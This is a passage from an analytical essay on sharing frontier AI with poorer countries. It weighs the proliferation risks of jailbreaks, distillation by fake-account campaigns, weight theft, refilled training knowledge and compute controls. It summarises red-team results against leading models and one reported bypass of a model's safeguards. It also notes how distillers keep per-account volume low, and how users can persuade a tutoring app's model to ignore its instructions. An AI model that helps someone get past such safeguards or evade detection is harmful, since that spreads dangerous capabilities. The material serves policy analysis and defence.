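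This approach depends entirely on the vetting and on the security of the vetted users. Someone who steals a trusted user's password immediately gets the access that a jailbreaker has to work for. Vetting also tends to favour organisations that the provider or its government already knows. When Anthropic restored Mythos 5 in June, it began with a set of US organisations that the government had approved, and it was still discussing foreign partners. A university in Dhaka or a ministry in La Paz may be just as trustworthy but has nobody to vouch for it. The Collaborative could vouch for such organisations, which might be one of the more useful things it could do without handling the weights.

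### Jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to give help that its safeguards should block. Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor if it only gets into the safety margin, where the answers are very unlikely to do harm. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them, so someone who has it can keep using it for further harmful requests.

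Fable 5's safeguards went through unusually extensive tests. In the weeks before launch, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests frontier models), several private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to get past them. Anthropic said on 12 June 2026 that none of these testers had found a universal jailbreak. But the company suspected that no provider can currently achieve perfect resistance, and thought somebody would probably find universal jailbreaks eventually. Its strategy was to make universal jailbreaks very difficult to produce, keep any other jailbreaks narrow, and watch closely enough to shut down attacks that succeed.

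A full-time employee works roughly 2,000 hours a year, so a state with fifty skilled people could probably match the thousands of hours of testing in a month or two. After release, an enormous number of users can also try to misuse the model for free. The tests are good evidence that an amateur or a small criminal group would find Fable 5 hard to misuse for serious hacking, but much weaker evidence that an intelligence agency would.

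Within days of the launch, the US government learned of a report in which researchers at Amazon had got past some of Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities and written code to show how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic tested other models on the same material. Several less capable models could find the same flaws, and every model tested, including Anthropic's own small model Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. The company concluded that the bypass had exposed only routine defensive work. By 30 June it had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

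Anthropic had an obvious interest in concluding that the bypass was trivial, but comparing it with other models is the right test. Researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation also agreed that both the old and the new model safeguards were extraordinarily strong. The episode also shows an advantage of keeping the weights, since Anthropic could change the protection for every user in the world at once, less than three weeks after the order.

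There was no agreed way to judge how serious the bypass was. Anthropic and several partners have since begun to draft one. Their proposal scores a jailbreak on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many harmful tasks it works for, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily someone could learn of it. An international scheme would need such a standard even more than a company does, because a recipient government and a supplier could easily disagree about whether a jailbreak was an emergency.

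Independent tests are less reassuring than the results for Fable 5 alone. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, drew on two years of testing. According to the UK government's summary, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, every system tested was still vulnerable to some form of bypass. But the time the institute's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase.

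Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, gave more detail in a talk that month, *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025). His team, which plays the part of the attacker, needed five hours to get past protections against biological misuse but only ten minutes for some other kinds of harmful content. Developers evidently put most of their effort into preventing the misuse they fear most. Open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. More capable models were hardly any safer, with scores on capability tests explaining less than a tenth of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks. Davies attributed the gains in protection to engineering effort. A body that buys access on behalf of poor countries therefore can't assume that the most capable model is also the best protected, and the cheapest contract may be with a developer that has spent little on filters.

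The results since then don't show steady progress. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The New York Times, 2026) reported that in May the institute's red team got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and obtained hacking tips. The institute shares such findings with the companies, which then try to fix the problem. In November, OpenAI disclosed regressions in jailbreak resistance in GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, according to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). The company adjusted what the models would refuse, which Mowshowitz judged a partial remedy.

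These times come from some of the best jailbreakers in the world, and a typical criminal would need longer or give up. But one expert can share a jailbreak with many people who could not have found it themselves.

The models behind the filters have meanwhile become more dangerous. On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* described a test on a simulated company network. The network's designers had put it through a security review and had not planted any way in. Both models solved the test with their safeguards against hacking switched off. OpenAI places GPT-6.2 Astra at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its own risk framework. Because the public versions have their protections on, these results indicate what someone with a successful universal jailbreak could now do, rather than what an ordinary customer can do. A filter that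 takes forty times as long to break may still leave people less safe if the model behind it has become much better at breaking into networks.

### Distillation

Someone who wants a model's abilities permanently can try to imitate the model instead of defeating its filters. Ho and colleagues noted in a 2023 footnote that it may be difficult to protect broadly deployed models from imitation. The main method is distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges that distillation is a legitimate technique, which companies regularly use to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. The dispute is about distilling someone else's model against its terms of use.

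In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A Taiwanese news report, 台灣產經新聞網's *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (2026), describes a June letter to two US senators in which Anthropic said that people linked to Alibaba had used about 25,000 fake accounts for more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. The Ukrainian article *Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba, Moonshot AI та DeepSeek* (Сизов, 2026) reports that by September Anthropic had observed nearly 200 million exchanges in five campaigns, including 151 million between May and July that it tied to Alibaba. That period overlaps with the one in the June letter, so the two Alibaba figures can't be added together.

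The June figures help explain why such campaigns are hard to spot. Accounts averaged about 1,150 exchanges over 45 days, or roughly 26 a day, which is fewer than many programmers make. Use was probably uneven, but an account with average use would not have stood out by volume. To detect the campaign, a provider would have to notice that thousands of apparently unrelated customers were behaving alike.

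US security agencies describe an organised trade behind these accounts. In September 2026, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from American models since at least late 2024. The companies spread their requests over several providers and resellers, some of which strip out information about the user, and use a grey market of intermediaries to get round location restrictions. The agencies add that the Chinese government was likely aware of this.

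#### How much the imitators gained

The agencies hold that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' development strategy, and that it makes training a frontier model significantly quicker and cheaper, but they give no figure for either saving. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that neither the agencies' advisory nor Anthropic's figures quantify how much distillation has contributed to China's wider AI sector. The number of exchanges measures effort, but not how much distillation improved the resulting model or how good the model would have been without it.

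The amount of text doesn't settle the question either. Developers usually train large models on trillions of tokens, so a few billion would be a tiny part of the total. But Stanford's Alpaca picked up much of the manner of a far more expensive model from a small set of sample answers. Distilled text probably matters most late in training, when a model already trained on a great deal of text learns to work through problems. The campaigns seem to have targeted this skill. According to Сизов, they sought Claude's ability to reason, write code, analyse data and carry out tasks with tools, and tried to obtain the step-by-step reasoning that Anthropic normally shows users only in summary.

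Some evidence suggests that copying answers from American models isn't enough to keep up with them. EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Export Controls and AI-Output Rules Pressure Chinese AI Developers* (2026) reported that limits on computing power might delay Z.AI's next model into 2027 and stretch the interval between Moonshot's major releases from about six months to a year or more. Both companies are on the agencies' list. If copying were enough, a chip shortage would matter much less. In July the UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart also found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models in cybersecurity. Distillation probably saves a competent laboratory a good deal of time and money but doesn't turn an incompetent one into a rival. There is reason for caution about the strongest claims, because the accusers are companies that compete with these laboratories and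 a government that wants to restrict them.

For proliferation, the safety of a copied model matters as much as its quality. Anthropic argues that models made by illicit distillation are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. This is plausible, because an imitator chooses which answers to train on and has no particular reason to include refusals, and the separate classifiers stay on the original provider's computers. These filters still offer some protection, since an imitator can't learn from answers the model never gave, but they mainly keep specific dangerous instructions from being copied. They don't prevent an imitator from copying the model's skill at reading code, which paying customers want and attackers can use to find security flaws.

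#### What providers do about it

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, describes defences that include training the model, protecting individual answers, finding coordinated campaigns and closing the accounts behind them. OpenAI particularly stresses keeping the exact record of a model's reasoning private, which it connects with cyber safety. Another model learns more from a worked solution than from the result alone. OpenAI also reported stronger protection against distillation in GPT-6.2, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both tightened their rules on using their models' answers to train outside models. The two companies and Google cooperate against these campaigns through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum.

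These measures can make wider access harder. Hiding a model's reasoning makes the model less useful to teachers and outside researchers, who want to see how it reached an answer. Strict identity checks exclude people without the required documents or a payment card. The agencies also report that distillers buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them across teams. But a school that can't afford twenty dollars a month for each teacher might share a subscription too, and a village business might well buy access through a local reseller. An automatic detector could mistake some of these intended beneficiaries for distillers. A Collaborative could help by registering such users itself, but it would then be responsible for them.

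### Stolen weights

Structured access also depends on the developer being the only one with the weights. Ho and colleagues noted, in the same footnote that mentions imitation, that it may be difficult to secure the systems that deliver a model to users against attempts to copy it. Theft is worse than a jailbreak or distillation because the thief gets the whole model and can do as much with it as anyone who downloads open weights.

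RAND, an American research organisation, proposed a scale for thinking about this in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). It has five security levels, each defined by the attackers that a developer could probably keep out:

| Security level | Attackers the developer could probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Skilled individuals looking for an easy opportunity |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
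| 4 | Routine operations by the leading state hacking organisations |
| 5 | The same organisations' highest-priority operations |

The gap between the top two levels is large. For the fifth, RAND envisioned an attack by roughly a thousand experts working for years on a single target with up to $1 billion. Its researchers thought that reaching that level of security would take years and require help from governments. They recommended, among other things, that developers keep the weights on as few systems as possible, give fewer people access to them, and prepare for dishonest employees as well as outside hackers.

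Developers have generally aimed below the top of RAND's scale. The stricter security standard that Anthropic adopted in May 2025 covered criminal groups and most insiders, but not states that target the company with their most sophisticated methods. Security has presumably improved since, and OpenAI stated in November 2026 that it had strengthened its own for GPT-6.2. Such statements are hard to place on the scale, however, and much of the detail has to remain secret for good reasons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* raises doubts about whether AI data centres could withstand the best-resourced attackers, and therefore about whether they could reach the fifth level. No one has publicly confirmed a theft of frontier weights, but this is only mildly reassuring because a competent intelligence service would try to hide it.

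Keeping the weights in-house still makes them easier to protect. An answer to a user is a few pages of text, whereas the weights of a frontier model probably fill a terabyte or more. A developer can therefore limit how fast data leaves the computers that hold the model, which hinders a thief far more than it does customers. It can also concentrate its guards and engineers on a small number of buildings.

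Widening access tends to put the weights in more places. Fable 5 was available through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as from Anthropic, and each additional host adds machines and staff that must be trusted. A government that wants fast service, or doesn't want its citizens' medical questions to leave the country, may ask for a data centre on its own soil. Its users would still have only structured access, but a copy of the weights would be within reach of the local authorities and anyone who could break into the building. A supplier might reasonably agree to this for one country with excellent security. Fifty such sites would be much harder to protect, because a thief would only need to break into the least secure one.

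### Permitted answers, harmful uses

Suppose these defences prevented all jailbreaks, imitation and theft. A ministry that runs its country's waterworks asks a leading model to find flaws in the software that controls the pumps. The ministry has passed every check and has a good reason for asking, so the provider grants it the kind of access that defenders get. The model finds a serious flaw and explains it. The ministry's engineers fix their own pumps, and somebody passes the explanation to the country's intelligence service, which knows that a neighbour uses the same software.

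No filter could have prevented this, because filters screen only text, and whether the text does harm depends on what people do with it afterwards. The provider could refuse all such requests, as it largely does for the public, but then the ministry would still have the flaw. Vetting customers more carefully would help against impostors, but less against an honest customer with a dishonest colleague or a government that changes after an election.

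Developers that sell access commercially also can't see whether a customer passes a model's answers to its parent company, or what the parent uses them for. The Financial Times found in July 2026 that OpenAI and Google were providing advanced AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, according to 台灣產經新聞網. The Pentagon has listed all three parent companies as linked to China's military. The sales were legal because the American restrictions covered mainland China and not Singapore, and OpenAI said that it allows some companies with Chinese ownership to use its services from permitted places. The subsidiaries may well use the services only for customer service and advertising.

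People can also use unrestricted help to build a restricted tool. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published tests of whether leading coding agents could re-create specialised biological AI tools from limited published information, and considered the implications for controls on access to such tools. If an agent can do this, vetting everyone who asks for a biological tool may not stop a competent programmer from rebuilding it with a general-purpose model. Each step would be ordinary programming work, such as reading a paper, preparing data or correcting errors. A provider that blocked those requests would lose most of its customers, but if it allowed them, it would see only ordinary software development in its logs.

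## Sharing applications, limited models or money

A provider that filters a general model has to judge every request, and it can't control what people do with the answers. It could instead share something less dangerous, such as an application that does one job, a model trained without the most hazardous material, or money. Each option loses some of the benefits a frontier model could bring a country, and some reduce the danger less than they seem to.

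### Starting with low-risk benefits

Dennis and colleagues distinguish between sharing resources, access to AI systems, and money. The best choice depends on what each party wants. A development agency that wants growth may be satisfied with cheap applications, whereas a government that wants independence will ask for chips and engineers. A leading AI state may care mostly about getting other countries to support its export controls.

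Dennis and colleagues warn that oversight gets harder as recipients become more varied. The harm from misuse could cross borders and hit poorer countries hardest, because they have less money to prevent or recover from it. Sharing can also equip new developers to compete at the frontier, which is what some plans intend. With more rivals, each developer may feel more pressure to cut safety testing short. Dennis and colleagues think these harms could outweigh the benefits. Applications probably add little to the competition, since a maths tutor, for example, is a poor starting point for building a rival frontier model.

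They advise starting now with whatever is clearly useful and carries little risk, such as digital infrastructure and narrow applications for health care, farming and public services. Donors could pay for the applications with prizes or advance market commitments, as they do for vaccines. Infrastructure may well be a better use of money in many places. Only 37% of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023, and phone masts would help connect the rest without spreading AI capabilities that could be used to attack a power grid. Cost is another obstacle. In early 2025, moderate use of a leading model through its API cost about $18 a month, or roughly 17% of monthly GDP per person in Ethiopia.

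### A maths tutor in Sierra Leone

Some of the best evidence that an AI application can help a poor country comes from Port Loko District in Sierra Leone. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a randomised trial there with 1,763 pupils in 48 maths classes at 12 junior secondary schools. In each school and grade, the researchers randomly assigned half the classes to use Guided Learning, a feature of Google's Gemini chatbot that leads pupils towards an answer by asking questions. The researchers asked for 12 hours of use over eight weeks, in two of the four weekly maths lessons, and the classes averaged about 15. The teacher introduced the topic, pupils worked on it in pairs at a shared tablet or computer, and the teacher then led a discussion. Teachers in both groups got the same training, and an outside firm set and scored the tests without knowing which pupils had used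 Gemini.

The Gemini classes gained 0.258 standard deviations more than the others, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. Google and Fab AI equate this with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in low- and middle-income countries, where, by their reckoning, a year of school adds 0.15 to 0.2 standard deviations. Sixty-nine per cent of pupils in the Gemini classes reached the full 12 hours, whereas voluntary take-up of new educational tools is often around 5%.

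The estimate is not very precise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.49. Pupils who were already good at maths gained most. Each standard deviation of starting ability added 0.195 to the gain, so a pupil one standard deviation below average would have gained only about 0.06. Ghahramani (2026) acknowledges this gap on behalf of Google DeepMind in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, and promises trials in more countries. It's also hard to tell how much of the gain came from the AI, because the other classes had ordinary lessons. Tablets alone, or any decent maths software, might have produced part of it. Still, Google registered its analysis plan in advance, and a gain of this size in eight weeks is impressive even if the true figure is somewhat lower.

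### The general model under the application

Guided Learning is a way of using Gemini, and the pupils in Port Loko were talking to Google's most capable general models of the time. The trial lasted nine weeks because the schools started at different times, and pupils used Gemini 2.5 Pro for the first six weeks and Gemini 3.0 Pro for the last three. The model changed because Google updated it for everyone in November. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) notes that Google DeepMind had warned, in its documentation for a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, that revisions within months might reach a critical level of ability to help novices do harm. An application can therefore become more dangerous when the model behind it is updated, even if the application itself stays the same.

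In most such applications, the developer writes standing instructions, for example to act as a patient tutor and discuss only mathematics, and the application sends them to the general model along with whatever the user types. The instructions influence the model's behavior but don't limit what it is able to do. A user who persuades the model to ignore them can use the general model, subject only to the provider's usual filters. If a careless developer leaves the application's API key where users can find it, they can bypass the tutor and send requests to the model directly.

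In Port Loko, 97.4% of messages were on topic. This is encouraging for teachers, but it is weak evidence about security because few of the users were probably trying to build a weapon. They were children sharing a screen in a supervised classroom.

Developers can restrict the model more tightly. An application for farmers might accept only a photograph of a leaf and return one of forty diagnoses with a standard treatment. Nobody can use it to get hacking advice, because it accepts no questions and gives no other answers. The developer could go further and use a small model trained only on pictures of leaves, so that stolen weights would only help someone recognise plant diseases. But the farmer can't ask whether the recommended spray is safe near a well, or what to do if the shop has run out. Allowing more kinds of input and output makes an application more helpful, but also exposes a little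 more of the general model.

A donor who chooses applications in advance also has to guess which will be useful. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh compare AI with the steam engine and the electric motor, which people adapted to many tasks and built on with further inventions. If AI resembles them, much of its value lies in uses that no donor has thought of, and a list of approved applications would exclude these. Dennis and colleagues doubt that anyone could easily share advanced AI without the abilities most relevant to national security, and suspect that such restricted sharing might bring limited benefits. The United Nations panel that recommended narrower systems was less convinced that frontier models bring wide productivity gains. The panel may well be right about schools and clinics, since teaching eighth-grade maths hardly requires the best model. It is less likely to be right about scientific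 research or software, where users keep meeting new kinds of problem.

### Training a model without dangerous knowledge

Developers could give a country a more flexible tool by removing hazardous knowledge from a general model before sharing it. Refusal training doesn't do this, because the model still has the knowledge it declines to give. O'Brien and colleagues tried to prevent their models from acquiring such knowledge by removing documents related to biological threats from the training text and then training several models from scratch.

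A language model extracted a list of characteristic terms from 24,453 documents on dual-use biology. A simple program searched the training text for these terms, and over 90% of documents passed without further checks. The strict version of the filter removed the rest, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9% in the final stage. In a less strict version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents in the final stage and restored roughly half of them. Filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training.

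The models had 6.9 billion parameters, or weights, which is small by current standards. The researchers tested them with questions on harmless knowledge related to biological weapons. They had to clean up the test first, because always picking the longest of the four answers would have scored 46%. On a version that didn't show the possible answers together, the filtered models did no better than chance. These models did about as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge, common sense and ordinary biology.

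The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the missing kind of text, over 10,000 steps. Protections that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps, but the filtered models were still substantially resistant after all 10,000. They also still lacked the knowledge after further training on unrelated text, which quickly undid one of the best older protections. This helps with sharing because a university could probably adapt such a model to a local language without accidentally making it dangerous.

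O'Brien and colleagues don't claim this would stop a determined attacker. Their attack took about 17 hours on two advanced chips, and someone who can run 100 steps of training can usually run many more. They expect good training text to be harder to get than computing power, since the dataset and test questions they used had cost over $200,000 to make. A state could easily pay that, but a lone amateur probably couldn't, and would also need to know which text was any good.

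A filtered model can still answer questions about dangerous knowledge in a paper that a user pastes in or that the model finds with a search tool. Adding an older protection largely prevented this, but no defense the researchers tried withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied documents. A provider that keeps the weights could use this ability to its advantage by putting dual-use knowledge in a separate library and opening it only to trusted users. A vaccine laboratory with access to the library could then use the same filtered model as a school.

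#### Larger models and lost benefits

Filtering training data seems to become more effective as models grow. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens rather than whole documents. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was only as good at the removed subject as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. When they removed whole documents instead, the equivalent figure was about 1/30. It is still uncertain whether this trend continues up to frontier models, which are vastly larger.

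Their models were too small to have seriously dangerous abilities, so they removed medical knowledge as a stand-in. The filtered models scored at about chance on medical exams, and their answers to ordinary health questions were ten times less correct. The experiment succeeded, but it also shows how much useful knowledge a model can lose if developers filter too broadly. Nobody proposes to remove all of medicine from a model for poor countries, but some useful medicine overlaps with dangerous knowledge. When O'Brien and colleagues checked how much ordinary biology their models had kept, they left out virology and medical genetics because these overlapped with the knowledge they wanted to remove. Their finding that the models lost nothing else therefore doesn't show whether a filtered model could help a clinic facing a viral outbreak.

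Developers also have to find the dangerous text, and *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) calls labelling it accurately at scale a critical challenge. The paper studies an alternative in which training pushes the unwanted knowledge into particular parameters, which the developer then removes. An earlier method of this kind worked even when the labels caught only half of the harmful examples. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with training that suppresses a subject. In a one-billion-parameter model, an attacker then needed over 20 times as much medical text to restore the missing knowledge as after filtering alone. These methods make relearning slower and more expensive, which helps most against people with little money and few good documents.

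### Removing hacking skill

The Chinese laboratory Moonshot tried to remove a different hazard from a far larger model by taking material about cyberattacks out of its training. Moonshot announced the model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October 2026. It has open weights and nearly 3 trillion parameters. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of Moonshot's own test, in which a model has to exploit real software flaws. The previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3% of the tasks. A version of the new model trained on the cyberattack material solved 90.5%, and the released version solved 81%. The cuts therefore removed fewer than 10 of the 57 percentage points that the new training would have added.

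One likely reason is that the cuts came after Kimi K3 had already learned whatever its original data contained. The announcement on the Kimi website describes the new model as K3 with much more training on top, whereas O'Brien and colleagues trained their models from scratch. They suspect that filtering works on precise facts that appear in only a small share of documents. The other reason is probably that exploiting a flaw depends heavily on understanding how programs behave, which a model learns from ordinary code. K3.1 Pro came within a point of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on a test of coding agents. A developer could probably make such a model much worse at hacking only by making it worse at programming, which is much of what users want from it.

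Moonshot had the more modest aim of not pushing the limits of what freely available models can do. By that standard the cuts worked. The full version of K3.1 Pro would have beaten DeepSeek's rival open model, which scored 85.7% by Moonshot's count, but the released version didn't. A country that receives K3.1 Pro still gets a capable hacking tool, though, and none of these scores measures how cheaply someone with the weights could train the missing skill back in.

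### Narrow biological tools

Specialised models can be dangerous too, so limiting a tool to one task only helps if that task is harmless. A program that designs drugs has to predict which molecules are poisonous to avoid them, so its user can also search for poisons. Researchers demonstrated this in 2022 by inverting a model for designing medicines so that it generated lethal compounds, according to *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026).

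*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a count of 1,107 biological tools already in circulation across 76 countries. Of 57 leading tools that researchers examined closely, 82.5% had at least one open-source component. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that 23% of the highest-performing tools had high potential for misuse, and both sources report that 61.5% of these were fully open. If these figures come from the same 57 tools, as seems likely, about 13 had high potential for misuse, and eight of those were fully open. An expert could review those eight one by one, but they are more than enough to cause harm. A separate survey of 375 biological tools found protections of any kind in only 3%.

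Filtering training data is less reassuring for protein models than for language models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) tested models that learn from protein sequences much as a chatbot learns from text. Removing data on viruses made a model with 3 billion parameters clearly worse at predictions about viral proteins. But after further training on the withheld data, there was no measurable difference between it and an unfiltered model. Anyone who can obtain the sequences can presumably restore the lost ability in the same way.

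Using these tools well has so far taken laboratory skill and specialist knowledge, which keeps out most amateurs. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* warns that this may change once AI agents can run the tools. A general model could then supply some of the expertise its user lacks, so two systems that seemed acceptable separately would be more dangerous together. Someone deciding whether to share a narrow tool therefore has to consider which general models the recipients already have.

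*ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents in biology, suggests dividing abilities more finely. Widely available models would lack the most dual-use abilities, but accredited researchers could still get them after identity checks. Among the abilities tested, help with evading the checks on DNA orders would be restricted for everyone, while help with designing DNA fragments and operating laboratory robots would be available at different levels to different users. This seems more promising than allowing or banning all help with biology, although it again requires vetting the researchers.

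### Money

Sharing money doesn't give anyone a model, so it doesn't directly spread dangerous capabilities. The Windfall Clause is one way to raise the money. Dennis and colleagues also discuss taxing AI profits to pay for foreign aid, and a public fund that would buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends abroad. The fund would grow with the industry, so it would pay most when AI was causing the most economic upheaval. But recipients could spend the money on chips, and the proliferation risk would then depend on what suppliers and export rules let them buy.

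The main weakness of sharing money is that the givers may not pay. In 2023, only five of 31 wealthy countries exceeded the United Nations target for foreign aid, 0.7% of national income. OpenAI originally capped its investors' returns and promised anything above the cap to a non-profit, but Dennis and colleagues cite reports that it planned to abandon this structure to attract investors. Someone also has to decide who gets the money. A government may waste or steal it, but if foreigners pay citizens directly, they are making decisions about another country's economy.

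Money also cannot always replace a technology. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh give the example of the Chamberlens, a family of London barber-surgeons who invented obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for more than three generations. If the family had given away its profits but kept the secret, the money could have paid for midwives but not for forceps, because nobody else could make them. AI is different as long as companies sell access, because a clinic with money can then buy whatever model it needs. But if a government or company withholds its best models, money cannot make up for the loss of uses that only those models have.

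Money also gives recipients no say in how AI is governed. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh distinguish between a claim to benefit from a technology and a right to help govern it, and think both are probably genuine. Money can satisfy only the first. A government that relies on AI dividends has no influence over which languages a model works well in, which jobs it replaces or which topics are off limits. A public fund could perhaps vote its shares, but it would need a large stake to have much influence on a company.

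### Consumers and makers

Applications have the same drawback as money. Smith, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI*, point out that the creators of an AI system largely decide which values go into it, through the training data and the limits on its use. They add that governments and international organisations increasingly treat open models as a way to build national capacity, because local developers can adapt them. A tutoring application does little to build that capacity. Pupils in Port Loko learned more maths, but Google designed the tutor and changed the model during the trial, so the project did not teach Sierra Leonean engineers how to build one. If all sharing worked like this, recipients would remain consumers of other countries' technology.

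The objection is right about control but overstates what people lose as consumers. Most countries didn't invent or build the vaccines and phones their citizens use, and Dennis and colleagues think most people almost certainly won't need to develop their own AI to benefit from it. Consumers can also shape what they use. Teachers in Port Loko designed their own lessons, and the education ministry authorised the trial. A company in Freetown could build a tutor on a foreign model, choosing the language and curriculum and training its own engineers in the process. Having the weights wouldn't guarantee independence either. Smith and colleagues observe that a shortage of compute limits what people can do with open models.

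A country can also gain influence without receiving more powerful technology. Dennis and colleagues propose "sharing governance", which means giving poorer countries a real part in international decisions about AI. They cite a United Nations comparison of seven recent agreements and initiatives. The G7 countries took part in all seven, while 118 countries took part in none. Joining such talks doesn't help anyone build a weapon. It doesn't guarantee much influence either, because a country that relies on a foreign application for its schools or hospitals has to bargain with a supplier that could threaten to switch it off.

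## Sharing computing power and know-how

A country that doesn't want its schools and hospitals to depend on a foreign application can ask for the chips, data and expertise to build its own. API access limits a recipient to what one model allows, and the provider can test that model before sharing it. A recipient with computing power and know-how can train a model that no outsider has tested, or alter an existing one, and use either without a provider's filters.

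### What chips make possible

Running a capable model that somebody else has published takes few chips. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro has nearly 3 trillion weights, which take up about 1.5 terabytes at four bits each. Nvidia's H200, a common AI chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so two ordinary servers with eight H200s each would probably be enough to run the model and use its hacking skill. Altering a model can take even less computing power, as the cheap attacks on Llama 2-Chat and on O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models showed.

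Training a frontier model from scratch is much harder to hide than altering an open one, because it takes many more chips. Suppliers can watch for new frontier developers by looking for very large orders, but criminals could alter open models with a number of chips that many universities already own. Large orders also matter for misuse, because more chips can run more copies of a model at once, so someone who could attack one company with two servers might attack hundreds with a data centre.

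### Owned, rented and managed compute

Suppliers provide compute in three main ways, which leave them with very different amounts of control:

| Arrangement | What the supplier can usually see | What the supplier can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Chips the recipient owns | Who bought them and where they were supposed to go | Later sales, repairs and software updates |
| Rented cloud compute | Who pays, how many chips they use and for how long, and how much data moves between the chips | The whole account, at any time |
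| Managed platform | All of that, plus the model, the training examples and the answers | A single training job or request |

On a managed platform, such as an API for fine-tuning, the provider supplies the model and the software, and the customer supplies only data. Customers who rent cloud compute can install whatever software they like. Cloud companies could technically inspect more of what their customers run, but contracts and encryption usually prevent it. Hospitals need that privacy for patient records, but it also benefits someone retraining an open model to write malware.

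Owning chips gives a country the most independence, because the chips keep working for years even if the seller disapproves of how they are used.

### The same chips for a hospital and a weapon

An AI chip mostly multiplies large tables of numbers, and it does this the same way whether the numbers represent X-ray images, sentences or the proteins of a virus. A health ministry might train a model to predict which mutations will help influenza escape this year's vaccine, and a weapons programme would want the same predictions. Even an inspector who read all of the ministry's code and data might be unable to tell the two projects apart until somebody used the results.

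A cloud provider can judge the size of a job and roughly what kind it is. Training a large model keeps thousands of chips busy and constantly exchanging data, day and night for weeks, while a model answering the public's questions has busy and quiet hours. So if a customer who claims to run a hospital booking system starts a job big enough to train a frontier model, the provider has good reason to ask questions. But the provider can't easily tell what subject a model is learning, and the jobs that matter for biological risk may be small. The protein model that regained its knowledge of viruses after further training had only 3 billion parameters.

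### Four kinds of control

Customer checks are the most basic control. A bank must find out who owns a company before opening an account, and a chip seller or cloud provider can do the same. This works well against a buyer with a bad record, but a new company with a clean name and a local director is hard to judge. The check also only establishes who the customer is at the time it is done.

A government can also set a limit on training runs and require cloud providers to report or refuse anything above it. *Frontier AI Regulation* mentioned 10²⁶ operations as a possible threshold. An H200 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and large training runs typically get perhaps 40% of that, so a customer would need about 30,000 of them for three months, an order no provider could overlook. A customer could divide the work among several providers, but slow connections between data centres would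 make it much harder to train a single model. A more serious weakness, which MAGIC's limit shares, is that as methods improve, developers can train more capable models each year without exceeding a fixed limit.

Location checks are meant to detect chips that have left the place where the buyer said they would be. A trusted server sends the chip a coded message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key built into the hardware. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 5 milliseconds can't be more than 500 kilometres away by cable. Johor, the centre of Malaysia's data centre industry, is about 2,600 kilometres from Shenzhen. If someone smuggled a chip from Johor to Shenzhen, its reply to a server in Johor would take at least 26 milliseconds, and the smuggler couldn't shorten that time much.

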